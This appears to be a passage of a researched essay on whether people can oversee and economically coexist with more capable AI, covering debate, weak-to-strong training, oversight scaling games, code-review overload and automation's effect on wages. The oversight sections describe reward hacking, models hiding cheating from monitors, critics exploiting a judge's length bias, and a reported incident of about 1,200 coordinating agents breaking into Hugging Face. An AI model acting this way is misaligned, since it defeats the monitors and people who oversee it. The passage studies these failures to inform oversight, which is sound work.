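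The meta-analysis covers experiments from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems in it are old. Newer systems are better at explaining their answers, which could help people judge when to trust them. They are also better at the tasks, which leaves people fewer mistakes to correct.

### AI tools for human reasoning

People who want to keep pace need to understand and decide better with AI than they would without it. Requiring them and the AI together to outperform whichever is better alone is too strict a test. Studies find that people with AI usually do better than people alone, which is encouraging. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks tools built to help people understand and decide better could greatly improve how they work out what is true.

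Forethought's article describes possible software that traces a claim to its original source, highlights language that persuades without informing, and shows how often a politician or company has been right. Other tools would give anyone forecasts as good as those of the best human forecasters, or prepare detailed briefings for officials facing important decisions. AI could do this work cheaply enough to use it everywhere, and could bring knowledge from one group of specialists to others who need it. A reader commenting on the article argues that most of the benefit would come from clerical work, such as tracing evidence and finding the best arguments on each side, rather than from new insights.

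People could check some of these tools without matching their abilities. If a forecasting system has given a 70% chance to a thousand events and about 700 happened, a minister has good reason to take its next 70% forecast seriously, even if she cannot follow its reasoning. It is also easy to check whether a tool has traced a quotation to the right source. But a record of short-term forecasts is much weaker evidence that a forecast about a pension system in 2060 is reliable, and there may never be a clear way to test an explanation of why a policy failed.

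Forethought describes designs and possibilities rather than trial results, and gives more space to risks than to benefits. People might trust an early, faulty tool so much that a better one could not replace it. Someone could build a tool that subtly favours its owner. People who let AI do their thinking might lose the ability to think critically, which is the enfeeblement worry again. Forethought expects both good and bad changes to reinforce themselves, because people who reason well are better at choosing tools that help them reason. It therefore thinks the first widely used tools could matter a great deal.

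The learning trials suggest that one way to build such tools is to have them ask for the user's own view before giving hints and explanations. A student has time for this slower method, but an official with twenty decisions to make in a morning would probably ask for the answer. She might reasonably save the slower method for the subjects she most needs to understand.

Forethought concedes that technological progress could become too fast for people to keep up with, whatever help they have. A good briefing can improve what a person reads in an hour, but at 45 bits a second, the highest of the earlier estimates for reading, they can take in only about 20 kilobytes in that time.

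## Overseeing systems that know more than their overseers

Someone who can take in only 20 kilobytes an hour cannot read everything an AI system writes, but supervisors rarely read everything. A company's directors see a few hundred pages a year about the work of thousands of employees, most of whom know their own jobs better than any director does. If people can supervise AI this way, by checking a little of its work and having good reason to trust the rest, premise 4 is false and they can keep pace.

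### How people supervise experts

Most auditors could not run the companies they audit, but they can check the accounts because checking them is easier than running a company. An auditor can check whether a company has the money it claims by writing to its bank. This only works if someone does it properly. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably did not exist, though auditors had approved its books for years.

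A judge who has never studied engineering can decide why a bridge collapsed, because each side calls its own expert and has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Directors who don't understand a chief executive's strategy can wait to see whether profits rise, and dismiss her if they don't. Supervising someone who knows more than you works best when the work is easier to check than to do, when results appear in time to act on them, and when the supervisor can set experts against each other and dismiss them.

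*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, adds that overseers must be willing to step in, which depends partly on what they would lose by doing so. A factory manager who would have to stop production to investigate a small doubt will often let it pass.

AI meets these conditions only in some cases. Formal proofs and much software, which programmers can test, are easier to check than to produce, but a pension reform is not. It is easy to have AI systems challenge each other's work, though two copies of one model may miss the same errors. People can check a weather forecast the next day, while a mistake in a pension plan may take decades to appear. A company can stop using an AI system it distrusts, but if it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work, it will probably have to replace the system with another one.

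Developers can retrain an AI system until it behaves differently, a power no board has over a chief executive. But somebody has to judge which behaviour to reward, and if a behaviour fools the judge, training rewards it. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let weaker judges reliably supervise stronger AI systems. Two of the best known are debate and weak-to-strong training.

### Debate

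In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a weaker judge. The systems defend different answers to a question, taking turns to make arguments and attack each other's. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that system. The researchers hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one, which would make honesty the best way to win.

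Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, far too many for the judge to check. She asks both for their result at the halfway point. If they disagree there, they first diverged in the first half, and if they agree, they diverged in the second. She then asks about the middle of that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left, and she can check that step herself. A system that lied about the final result must also have lied about some step, and she finds that step through the debate.

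A theorem from the 2018 proposal extends this idea. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises it, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can correctly answer any question in a class called PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take longer than the age of the universe. One example is working out which player would win the board game Hex on a huge board if neither made a mistake. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that the judge needs to inspect very little of the transcript.

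Perfect play is a strong assumption. In the calculation, the honest system could find the lie because it had done every step itself. But a dishonest system might offer an argument with hundreds of plausible steps, one of them wrong, and its opponent might know that the conclusion is false without being able to tell which step fails. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A 2025 design called prover-estimator debate is meant to address this problem and provably works under certain mathematical conditions, but it is hard to know whether arguments about medicine or politics would meet those conditions.

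The theorem also assumes that the judge gets the last small question right. A real judge might prefer the speaker who sounds more confident.

### Trials with real judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 non-expert judges. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, some judges instead questioned a single AI adviser told to defend one answer whether or not it was true.

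| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but 57.6% accuracy is far too low to rely on when guessing would give 50%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

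The single adviser was a weak comparison for debate because it had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A person with a good AI system would normally just ask it for the answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall gain from giving human judges several kinds of help. It also identified no published test, using human judges and a modern leading model, in which any oversight method had beaten asking the model directly. The 2026 trial does not provide one. Debate is worth the trouble mainly when people have reason to suspect that the system would deceive them if they asked it directly, but a deceptive system will also choose its arguments carefully.

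A debater's style can sway judges whether or not the debater is right. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In some versions, they rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. Across 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. An honest debater who would otherwise win 60% of the time could win only about 51% against an opponent using these tricks.

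Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary jargon and padding may have less effect than their results suggest. But training selects arguments in much the same way, by rewarding the ones that win.

AI judges do better when they can check what a critic tells them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weaker models to judge whether stronger models had solved programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points under the main set of instructions, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to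 repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference compared with a single criticism.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the problems all had answers a computer could grade. But the result fits what happens in court, where an expert witness is much more useful to a judge who asks how he knows than to one who simply writes down what he says.

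### Training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor

To train a system to behave well, a developer needs examples labelled as good or bad behaviour. If the system is more capable than the people labelling them, the labels will sometimes be wrong. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in 2023, using a small model to represent people and a large model to represent a future system more capable than they are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the method, weak-to-strong training, as training a strong model on labels from a weaker one.

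In the experiment, researchers first train the small model on a task and have it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then train the large model on those labels, and train another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels scores 80%, then training on the small model's labels has recovered 15 of a possible 20 points, or 75% of the gap. Burns and colleagues found that GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2 could perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks.

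A large model can outperform its teacher because it already knows a great deal before the teaching begins. Similarly, a physics student working from an answer key with occasional misprints will soon see that the answers mostly follow the laws of physics, and may learn to ignore the misprints. But if the key's errors follow a pattern, such as always marking the longer answer as correct, she can score best by learning that pattern instead of physics.

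That is roughly what happened in a newer experiment at Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model to judge its answers and assign rewards. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems itself. The trained model reached 72.6%, but then its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising. It was learning to write wrong answers that the judge would accept, which is called *reward hacking*.

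Adding a critic that tried to show the judge what was wrong with each answer raised peak accuracy by only two points, to 74.7%. This closed about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed high through many further rounds of training. Debate looks better here than in the trials with human judges because it stopped the judge from getting worse as training continued.

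But the critic could cheat too. In early runs with no length limit, its criticisms grew longer and longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, but the limit also stops a critic from explaining a complicated mistake. They think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Christiano and Wiblin describe a similar problem in training generally, where penalising models for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

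### How success falls as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how much harder oversight becomes as the overseen system gets further ahead of its overseer in capability. They had AI models play games in which an overseer, called the Guard, tries to stop an opponent, called Houdini. They rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini, using the formula for chess ratings, and compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

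The success rates below are estimates for a Houdini with a general rating 400 points above the Guard's. They already assume the Guard uses the best number of intermediate overseers.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
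| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The 51.7% success rate for Debate is much higher than the other figures, but barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success rates generally fall further as the capability gap grows.

How fast oversight success rates fall depends on how much general ability helps each side. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attackers more. More capable attackers were better at writing a backdoor that worked, but no better at hiding one. Engels and colleagues suggest designing oversight so that ability helps the overseer a lot and the opponent very little.

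In some games, extra ability also stops helping beyond a certain point. In one, two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers each turn, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. Once the Guard knows this trick, even a superintelligent Houdini can play no better than the Guard. Oversight would be much safer if the dangerous tasks were like this, but nobody knows of such a trick for detecting lies.

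The games also differ greatly from real supervision. The researchers told models to deceive, whereas a real system might learn to deceive in training and be better or worse at it. The backdoors were often obvious to people. Another model narrated the escape stories and decided how they ended. It used the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, in 12% of them, so its storytelling habits may have affected who won. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. The 10% for Backdoor Code comes from lines fitted to the ratings, and it is hard to reconcile with the games, where even the strongest attackers won hardly more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to real oversight. The finding that success depends on which side gains more from ability is more useful.

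Later work suggests that oversight need not become less successful as the gap widens, if the checking doesn't rely on the overseer's intelligence. In *FormalJudge* (2026), a small model picks out simple facts from a record of what an AI agent did, and a logic program checks whether those facts break the rules. With this method, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could detect deception by a model with 72 billion far better than the best ordinary AI judge could. The advantage grew as the deceiving model got larger. Like a formal proof, the method depends on people stating the rules correctly, and it also depends on the small model getting the facts right.

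### Passing trust up a chain

If a system is too far beyond people for them to oversee it directly, they might divide the gap into smaller ones. They would supervise a system slightly more capable than themselves, use that system to supervise the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and it succeeds only if every step does.

The model can be used to work out when a chain of overseers helps. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and the game gives the overseer, or Guard, a 400-point advantage over a Houdini with the same general rating.

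| Steps | General gap at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Each smaller step is less likely to fail, but more steps give the chain more chances to fail, so in this example four steps work better than one or eight. Even the best chain fails two times out of three. Chaining helps only if the overseers start with an advantage. Without one, a single step would succeed about 1% of the time, and two steps slightly less often.

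People would have to repeat the process whenever developers built a more capable generation. If the process had a 5% chance of failing each time, the chance of getting through 14 generations without a failure would be a little under half.

### More work than reviewers can read

Overseers can also fail on work they understand because there is too much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their number of code changes within a year. A colleague normally reviews each change before it is added to the code.

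The company reached its target in ten months. The average active developer went from 21 proposed changes a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90% of them. Total monthly changes roughly tripled because more people were also contributing, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. The percentages understate the growth in unreviewed changes because the total also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to roughly 99. Human reviewers commented on more changes than before, about 65 compared with 39, but not enough to keep up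 with AI.

Nothing obvious went wrong as a result. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. Perhaps people had been reviewing many changes that did not need review. But these measures would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. They also chose an unusually favourable company, which did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller changes.

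Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did show signs of it. That difference disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors equally, which suggests that a few very productive accounts caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, humans reviewed fewer than 30% of changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that people closed most of their AI-coauthored changes without any explicit review.

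Reviewers can use AI as well. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of surveyed developers used it to understand changes or guide their reviews. Interviews suggested that people turned to AI review because they were already overwhelmed, and the survey provides no evidence that it removes the problem of having too much code to review.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes how much oversight an organisation could provide from how much it does provide, because a company may save time or money by doing less than it can. The software company in the first study could have slowed down to match its reviewers, but it let changes bypass them. Better methods of oversight would not have prevented that decision, and Smith's prediction that checking will become uneconomical is partly about such decisions.

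### Reading what AI systems write to themselves

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives supervisors working notes to check, even when the model knows more than they do. If a model writes that it will delete a failing test instead of fixing the program, a person or a second model can catch this before any harm is done.

A model's written reasoning is useful only if it shows what led to the answer. A model may leave out an important reason, or reach its answer in a way that never appears in words. If developers punish models for writing about cheating, the models may keep cheating but stop writing about it. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. This is worrying because the most capable systems give the answers that are hardest to check, so people most need to read the reasoning behind them.

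Even readable records help only if somebody notices what they mean. OpenAI understood the significance of its agents' unauthorised messages only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) reports METR's finding that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. Some recognised that what they were doing was unethical and did it anyway. Reading one agent's notes more carefully might not have revealed much, because the important fact was that so many agents were acting together.

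The incident also weakens the hope that supervisors can always set AI systems against each other, because these agents cooperated without being asked to. Debate relies on two systems competing because training rewards only the winner, but two debaters that found a way to cooperate could agree not to challenge some of each other's lies.

### AI supervising AI

No human team could read the messages of thousands of agents in real time, so some AI supervision of AI seems unavoidable. This is already normal at the software company, where AI reviewers look at more changes than people do. Kenton and colleagues think using one generation of models to judge the next is a natural way for AI development to proceed.

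A second overseer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two overseers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same actions, that figure stays at 10%, and the second overseer makes people more confident without catching anything new. AI judges seem to be closer to the second case. The best single judge in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three reached 89.61%. Three equally good judges with unrelated mistakes would have reached about 97% by majority vote. Judges from different developers might share fewer mistakes, but developers often train their models on similar text.

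Discussion among judges may not help. Carro and colleagues found that, in panels of similar judges, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they switched from a wrong answer to the correct one.

Errors can also grow when each model oversees the training of the next. Suppose an overseer slightly prefers confident writing to accurate writing. The model it trains learns to sound confident, and when that model becomes the next overseer, it may have an even stronger preference for confidence. The people in charge would see scores improve with every generation. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without the critic, rewards also rose as the answers got worse, and the researchers could tell only because they had the correct answers.

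People can't hand all oversight to AI, even if AI overseers do nearly all the reading. They have to decide what the overseers should look for, because no AI system can discover how much trade a city council would give up for quieter streets if the council has not decided. When an overseer raises an alarm, someone must be able to tell whether the alarm is correct, or at least which further test would settle the question. People also need evidence that the overseers work at all.

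One way to get this evidence is to plant known faults and count how many the overseers find, as airports do when they send dummy weapons through their scanners. Another is to break a claim into small checks a person can carry out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes accepting an AI system's claim only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. If that chance were one half and the checks were independent, ten of them would let through about one false claim in a thousand. A person could then be nearly certain of a result without understanding how the system reached it.

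Premise 4 is weakest where such checks exist, because they keep working however far AI pulls ahead. But each kind of work needs its own checks, and no one has invented them for most decisions in business or government. Planting faults is also limited, because people can plant only the faults they have thought of. And an overseer that can tell a test from real work may do well on the test and badly afterwards.

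## Work and income when AI does most tasks better

People who can no longer check or improve an AI system's work may still earn a living from their own work. Premise 5 is that people who cannot keep pace lose income, influence or control. Whether they lose income depends on what employers will pay people for work that a machine could do better.

Employers already hire people for tasks that the employers could do better themselves. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, borrows a textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs him anyway, because every hour he spent typing would be an hour away from making deals. The secretary is worse at typing but has a *comparative advantage* in it, which means that he gives up less by doing it than his employer would. Everyone has a comparative advantage in something. Smith accepts that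 AI may one day be better than people at every task, but still thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the great majority of people will have good jobs.

### A doctor who is worse than the machine

In Smith's main example, one unit of computing power can do either $1,000 worth of medical appointments or $2,000 worth of engineering. A human doctor does $200 worth of appointments in an hour. If she could instead do $20 worth of engineering in that hour, a unit of computing power would match five hours of her work in medicine and a hundred hours in engineering.

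A hospital would need a fifth of a unit of computing power to replace one hour of the doctor's appointments. Engineering firms would pay $400 for that much computing power, so the hospital would have to spend $400 to provide appointments worth $200. It employs the doctor instead, and if hospitals compete for doctors, she earns close to $200 an hour.

Now suppose companies build many more computers. They use them for the most valuable engineering first, so each extra computer goes to less valuable work and the price of computing falls.

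| Price of a unit of computing power | Cost of replacing an hour of the doctor's work | Most she can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

The doctor's comparative advantage is the same in every row. She is five times worse than the machine at medicine and a hundred times worse at engineering, so she should still practise medicine, but her wage has fallen by 95%. Comparative advantage determines which job she does, and the cost of the computing power that could replace her limits her wage. *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks while earning a fraction of their present wages.

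David Ricardo, the economist who worked out the theory of comparative advantage, came to believe that machines could hurt workers. The economist Paul Krugman explains that Ricardo changed his mind about the Industrial Revolution after seeing that some technologies can lower wages while making a country richer. Economists still debate whether that happened in early nineteenth-century Britain.

### Whether computing power stays scarce

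Smith argues that abundant computing power won't necessarily become cheap. More AI makes people richer, and they spend the extra money on what AI produces, which raises the value of its best uses. Using AI to see patients then means giving up more value elsewhere. He concludes that comparative advantage still matters however abundant computing power becomes.

He is right that the price of computing power can't fall to zero while people want more of what computers can make. But it could still fall far enough to lower the doctor's pay if demand for computing power grows more slowly than the supply.

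Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, built a model of this. He is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. In the model, AI can do every kind of valuable work if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Suppose that replacing a worker takes α units of it, and that one more unit adds an amount *A* to output. In work that people and AI both do, the wage is then:

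wage = A × α

No employer would pay more, because α units of computing power would do the same job. When computing power limits automation, *A* falls as more computers come into use but settles at a constant above zero. People therefore keep earning a wage, but it stops growing while the economy keeps growing.

Restrepo explains why specialisation between people and AI, like that between trading countries, would not permanently reserve any essential work for people. He calls work *bottleneck* work if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Examples include energy production and delivery. If only people did this work, their limited numbers would hold back the rest of the economy, so it would be profitable to have AI do it as well. People may keep doing other work, perhaps including hospitality and the arts, but it pays less than the cost of automating it, since otherwise somebody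 would automate it.

If output grows and wages do not, labour's share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21. If replacing each of four billion workers took 10^17 operations a second, replacing them all would take 4 × 10^26. Computing power would have to double about 19 times to reach that level, at which point labour could receive at most half of all income. Ten more doublings would lower that limit to 0.1%. If computing power doubled every two years, it would reach these two levels in 38 and 58 years. This could happen much sooner, because an AI system may need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

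### The race between machines and automation

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, examine what happens to wages on the way to full automation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, producing anything takes many small tasks, and machines can do every task up to a level of complexity that rises over time. People's work is valuable because only they can do the tasks above that level.

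Wages depend on how fast automation advances compared with how fast machines are built. The model starts with machines able to do 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital for each worker. If automation suddenly reached 82%, with no new capital, each automated task would have as many units of capital as each remaining task had workers. Beyond that point, there would be more than enough workers for the tasks that only people can do, so some would have to compete directly with machines, and everybody's wage would fall to what a unit of capital earns. At 99% automation, preventing this would take 99 units of capital for each worker.

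| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks that need people shrinks by 1% a year | Rise indefinitely, with output growing about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but some remain very hard | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

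With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. Meanwhile, output eventually grows 18% a year in the baseline AGI scenario.

Restrepo's result seems more optimistic than Korinek and Suh's, but the two are compatible. He proves that total wages are higher after AGI than before it, because if they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to and earn their old wages. But in his proof, the economy before AGI has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers without machines would also earn exactly 0.5. Today's workers already owe much of their pay to machines, so Restrepo's guarantee could hold even if most people earned much less than they do today.

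The fourth scenario also shows that a collapse in wages need not be permanent. Wages recover because people remain the only ones who can do some tasks, and investors eventually build enough machines to make workers scarce again. Nine years of low wages could still ruin people who have mortgages.

Society could also choose to keep some tasks for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even when full automation was technically possible. Restrepo doubts that a preference for people would survive if AI became much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far superior AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Probably few would, but the argument applies only when the buyer wants a result. Someone who goes to a friend's concert wants to hear the friend, which AI can't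 provide however much computing power it has.

### Wages too low to live on

Neither model so far has included anything that investors can't make more of. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds land. Suppose output depends on labour *L*, capital *K*, land *W* and technology *A*:

Y = A L^0.6 K^0.3 W^0.1

AI that can fully replace people adds to labour, *L*. If labour and capital both grow tenfold and nothing else changes, the wage falls by about 21%, because each worker has less land to work with. If both grow a millionfold, the wage falls by 75%, and technology would have to become four times as productive to keep it where it was.

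Barnett expects technology to improve enough for this at first, perhaps for many years, but not forever. Growth of even 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation runs out, more AI workers would mean lower wages.

In an economy of human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because people starve, labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. But if an AI worker needs less energy than a person, employers can keep adding AI workers after wages have fallen too low to feed a person. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that human comparative advantage would then exist "only in theory", because the resources that keep a person alive would produce more if used to run AI.

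Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. His argument about the limits of technology gives little support to the 20-year figure, since he thinks those limits are still far away. For the near term, he relies on the idea that AI workers could multiply faster than railways, factories and other equipment. That could happen, but AI might also help build the equipment.

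Korinek and Suh reach a similar result without assuming that technology runs out. In their business-as-usual scenario, some tasks always need people, but wages still peak after about ten years when they add a fixed resource that accounts for a tenth of output.

### What employment figures can show so far

Nothing like a collapse in wages has happened yet. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported no widespread displacement of workers, but they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their original study, from 2025, used records from the payroll company ADP and compared workers within the same firms, so that a bad year for one company would not look like an effect of AI. The rise in interest rates in 2022 and the end of a hiring boom in technology may also have hurt beginners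 in the same jobs.

AI's effects on employment could grow even if the technology stopped improving, because many firms have hardly started using it. In Census Bureau figures published in August 2026, 22% of American firms said they used AI, up from 18% eight months earlier.

In the most extreme scenario for 2030 in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher than it would be without AI, and pay in jobs that consist mainly of thinking is 11.5% lower. Workers move into other occupations, where pay grows faster than it otherwise would, so a plumber might gain while an accountant takes a serious loss.

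Wages could rise over the next few years even if Barnett and Restrepo are right. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise at first and collapse only when machines can do nearly everything. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, because people kept finding new tasks as machines took over old ones. That record is good evidence about machines that leave some tasks to people, but much weaker evidence about machines that can learn the new tasks too.

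### Why people are not horses

Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but their numbers fell sharply once people had cars. Smith explains that horses needed urban land for stables and human time for their care, and people found more profitable uses for both. He thinks humans could be outbid for energy in the same way. AI's owners might pay so much for it that other people could not afford fuel or even food.

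He does not think this is likely, partly because turning energy into computing power also requires chip factories, whose cost doubles about every four years. If the factories limit the supply of AI, its owners will have less reason to buy up the world's energy. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had claimed only that good jobs were possible. He also called for some limit on data centres to leave enough land and energy for people.

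The comparison with horses leaves out that horses owned nothing. A horse lived on what its owner spent on it, so it was in danger as soon as its work was worth less than the cost of keeping it. If it had owned valuable land, it could have lived on the rent. People can own land and shares, and in a democracy they can vote for a government that taxes those who have more. A retired teacher, for example, still has an income even though nobody pays her to work any more.

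But this protects only people who have property or a government that will support them. Smith gives the example of India in the late nineteenth century, where growing crops for sale may have worsened a famine that killed millions. Markets sent resources to richer people far away, and the victims could not afford the food.

### Living without wages

Barnett expects most people to become much richer even if their wages collapse. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that people will live on investments, rent and government payments. They run a company that aims to automate all work as soon as possible, so they have an interest in making the prospect attractive.

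They compare humanity's future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 on a pension of at least $5,700 a month. They calculate that if AI made the American economy ten times larger and tax revenue grew in proportion, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year. They expect the government to share the money because rich countries have done so before. Over the past century, public social spending in those countries has risen from less than 10% of national income to between 15% and 35%.

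The sums show that a society could easily afford to support people who don't work, but not that it would. Qatar's migrants, for example, live in the same rich economy as its citizens but can't claim most of its benefits. After full automation, an American citizen might be in a similar position to a Qatari pensioner, but someone in a poor country with no AI industry could be worse off than the migrants, who at least get paid. Social spending also grew when governments needed healthy, educated workers, and full automation would remove that reason to look after people.

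### Who owns the machines

If income comes from capital, people's incomes depend on how much capital they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel examine Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because extra tools are of little use without extra workers to use them. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns therefore fell and the workers who used it became more valuable. If robots needed no workers, this correction would disappear and Piketty's claim would hold.

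Ownership of capital is already much more unequal than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US figure at 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all. Poorer owners mostly have houses, and better AI will not make a typical house produce more.

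Small differences in saving would then grow into large differences in wealth. Suppose two families each own $100,000 of shares that return 20% a year. One reinvests nine-tenths of the return and the other reinvests half. After 50 years the first family has about $390 million and the second about $12 million, so the first is 33 times as rich. The second family would still be very comfortable, but a third family that started with nothing and had no wages would have nothing.

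People in Silicon Valley call the third family's position the "permanent underclass", and many use the phrase half-jokingly to explain why they are in a hurry to get rich. It can mean that people never rise from the bottom but live better than almost anyone does now, or that they are poor. Only the second outcome is a loss of income, though the first could still leave people with less influence if money buys political power.

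Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) challenges Trammell and Patel's claims that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. It also criticises their essay for making it hard to separate several questions, such as how easily machines replace workers and who ends up paying a tax. This criticism is fair, because a reader could accept that labour's share will fall and still doubt that the rich will always earn higher returns.

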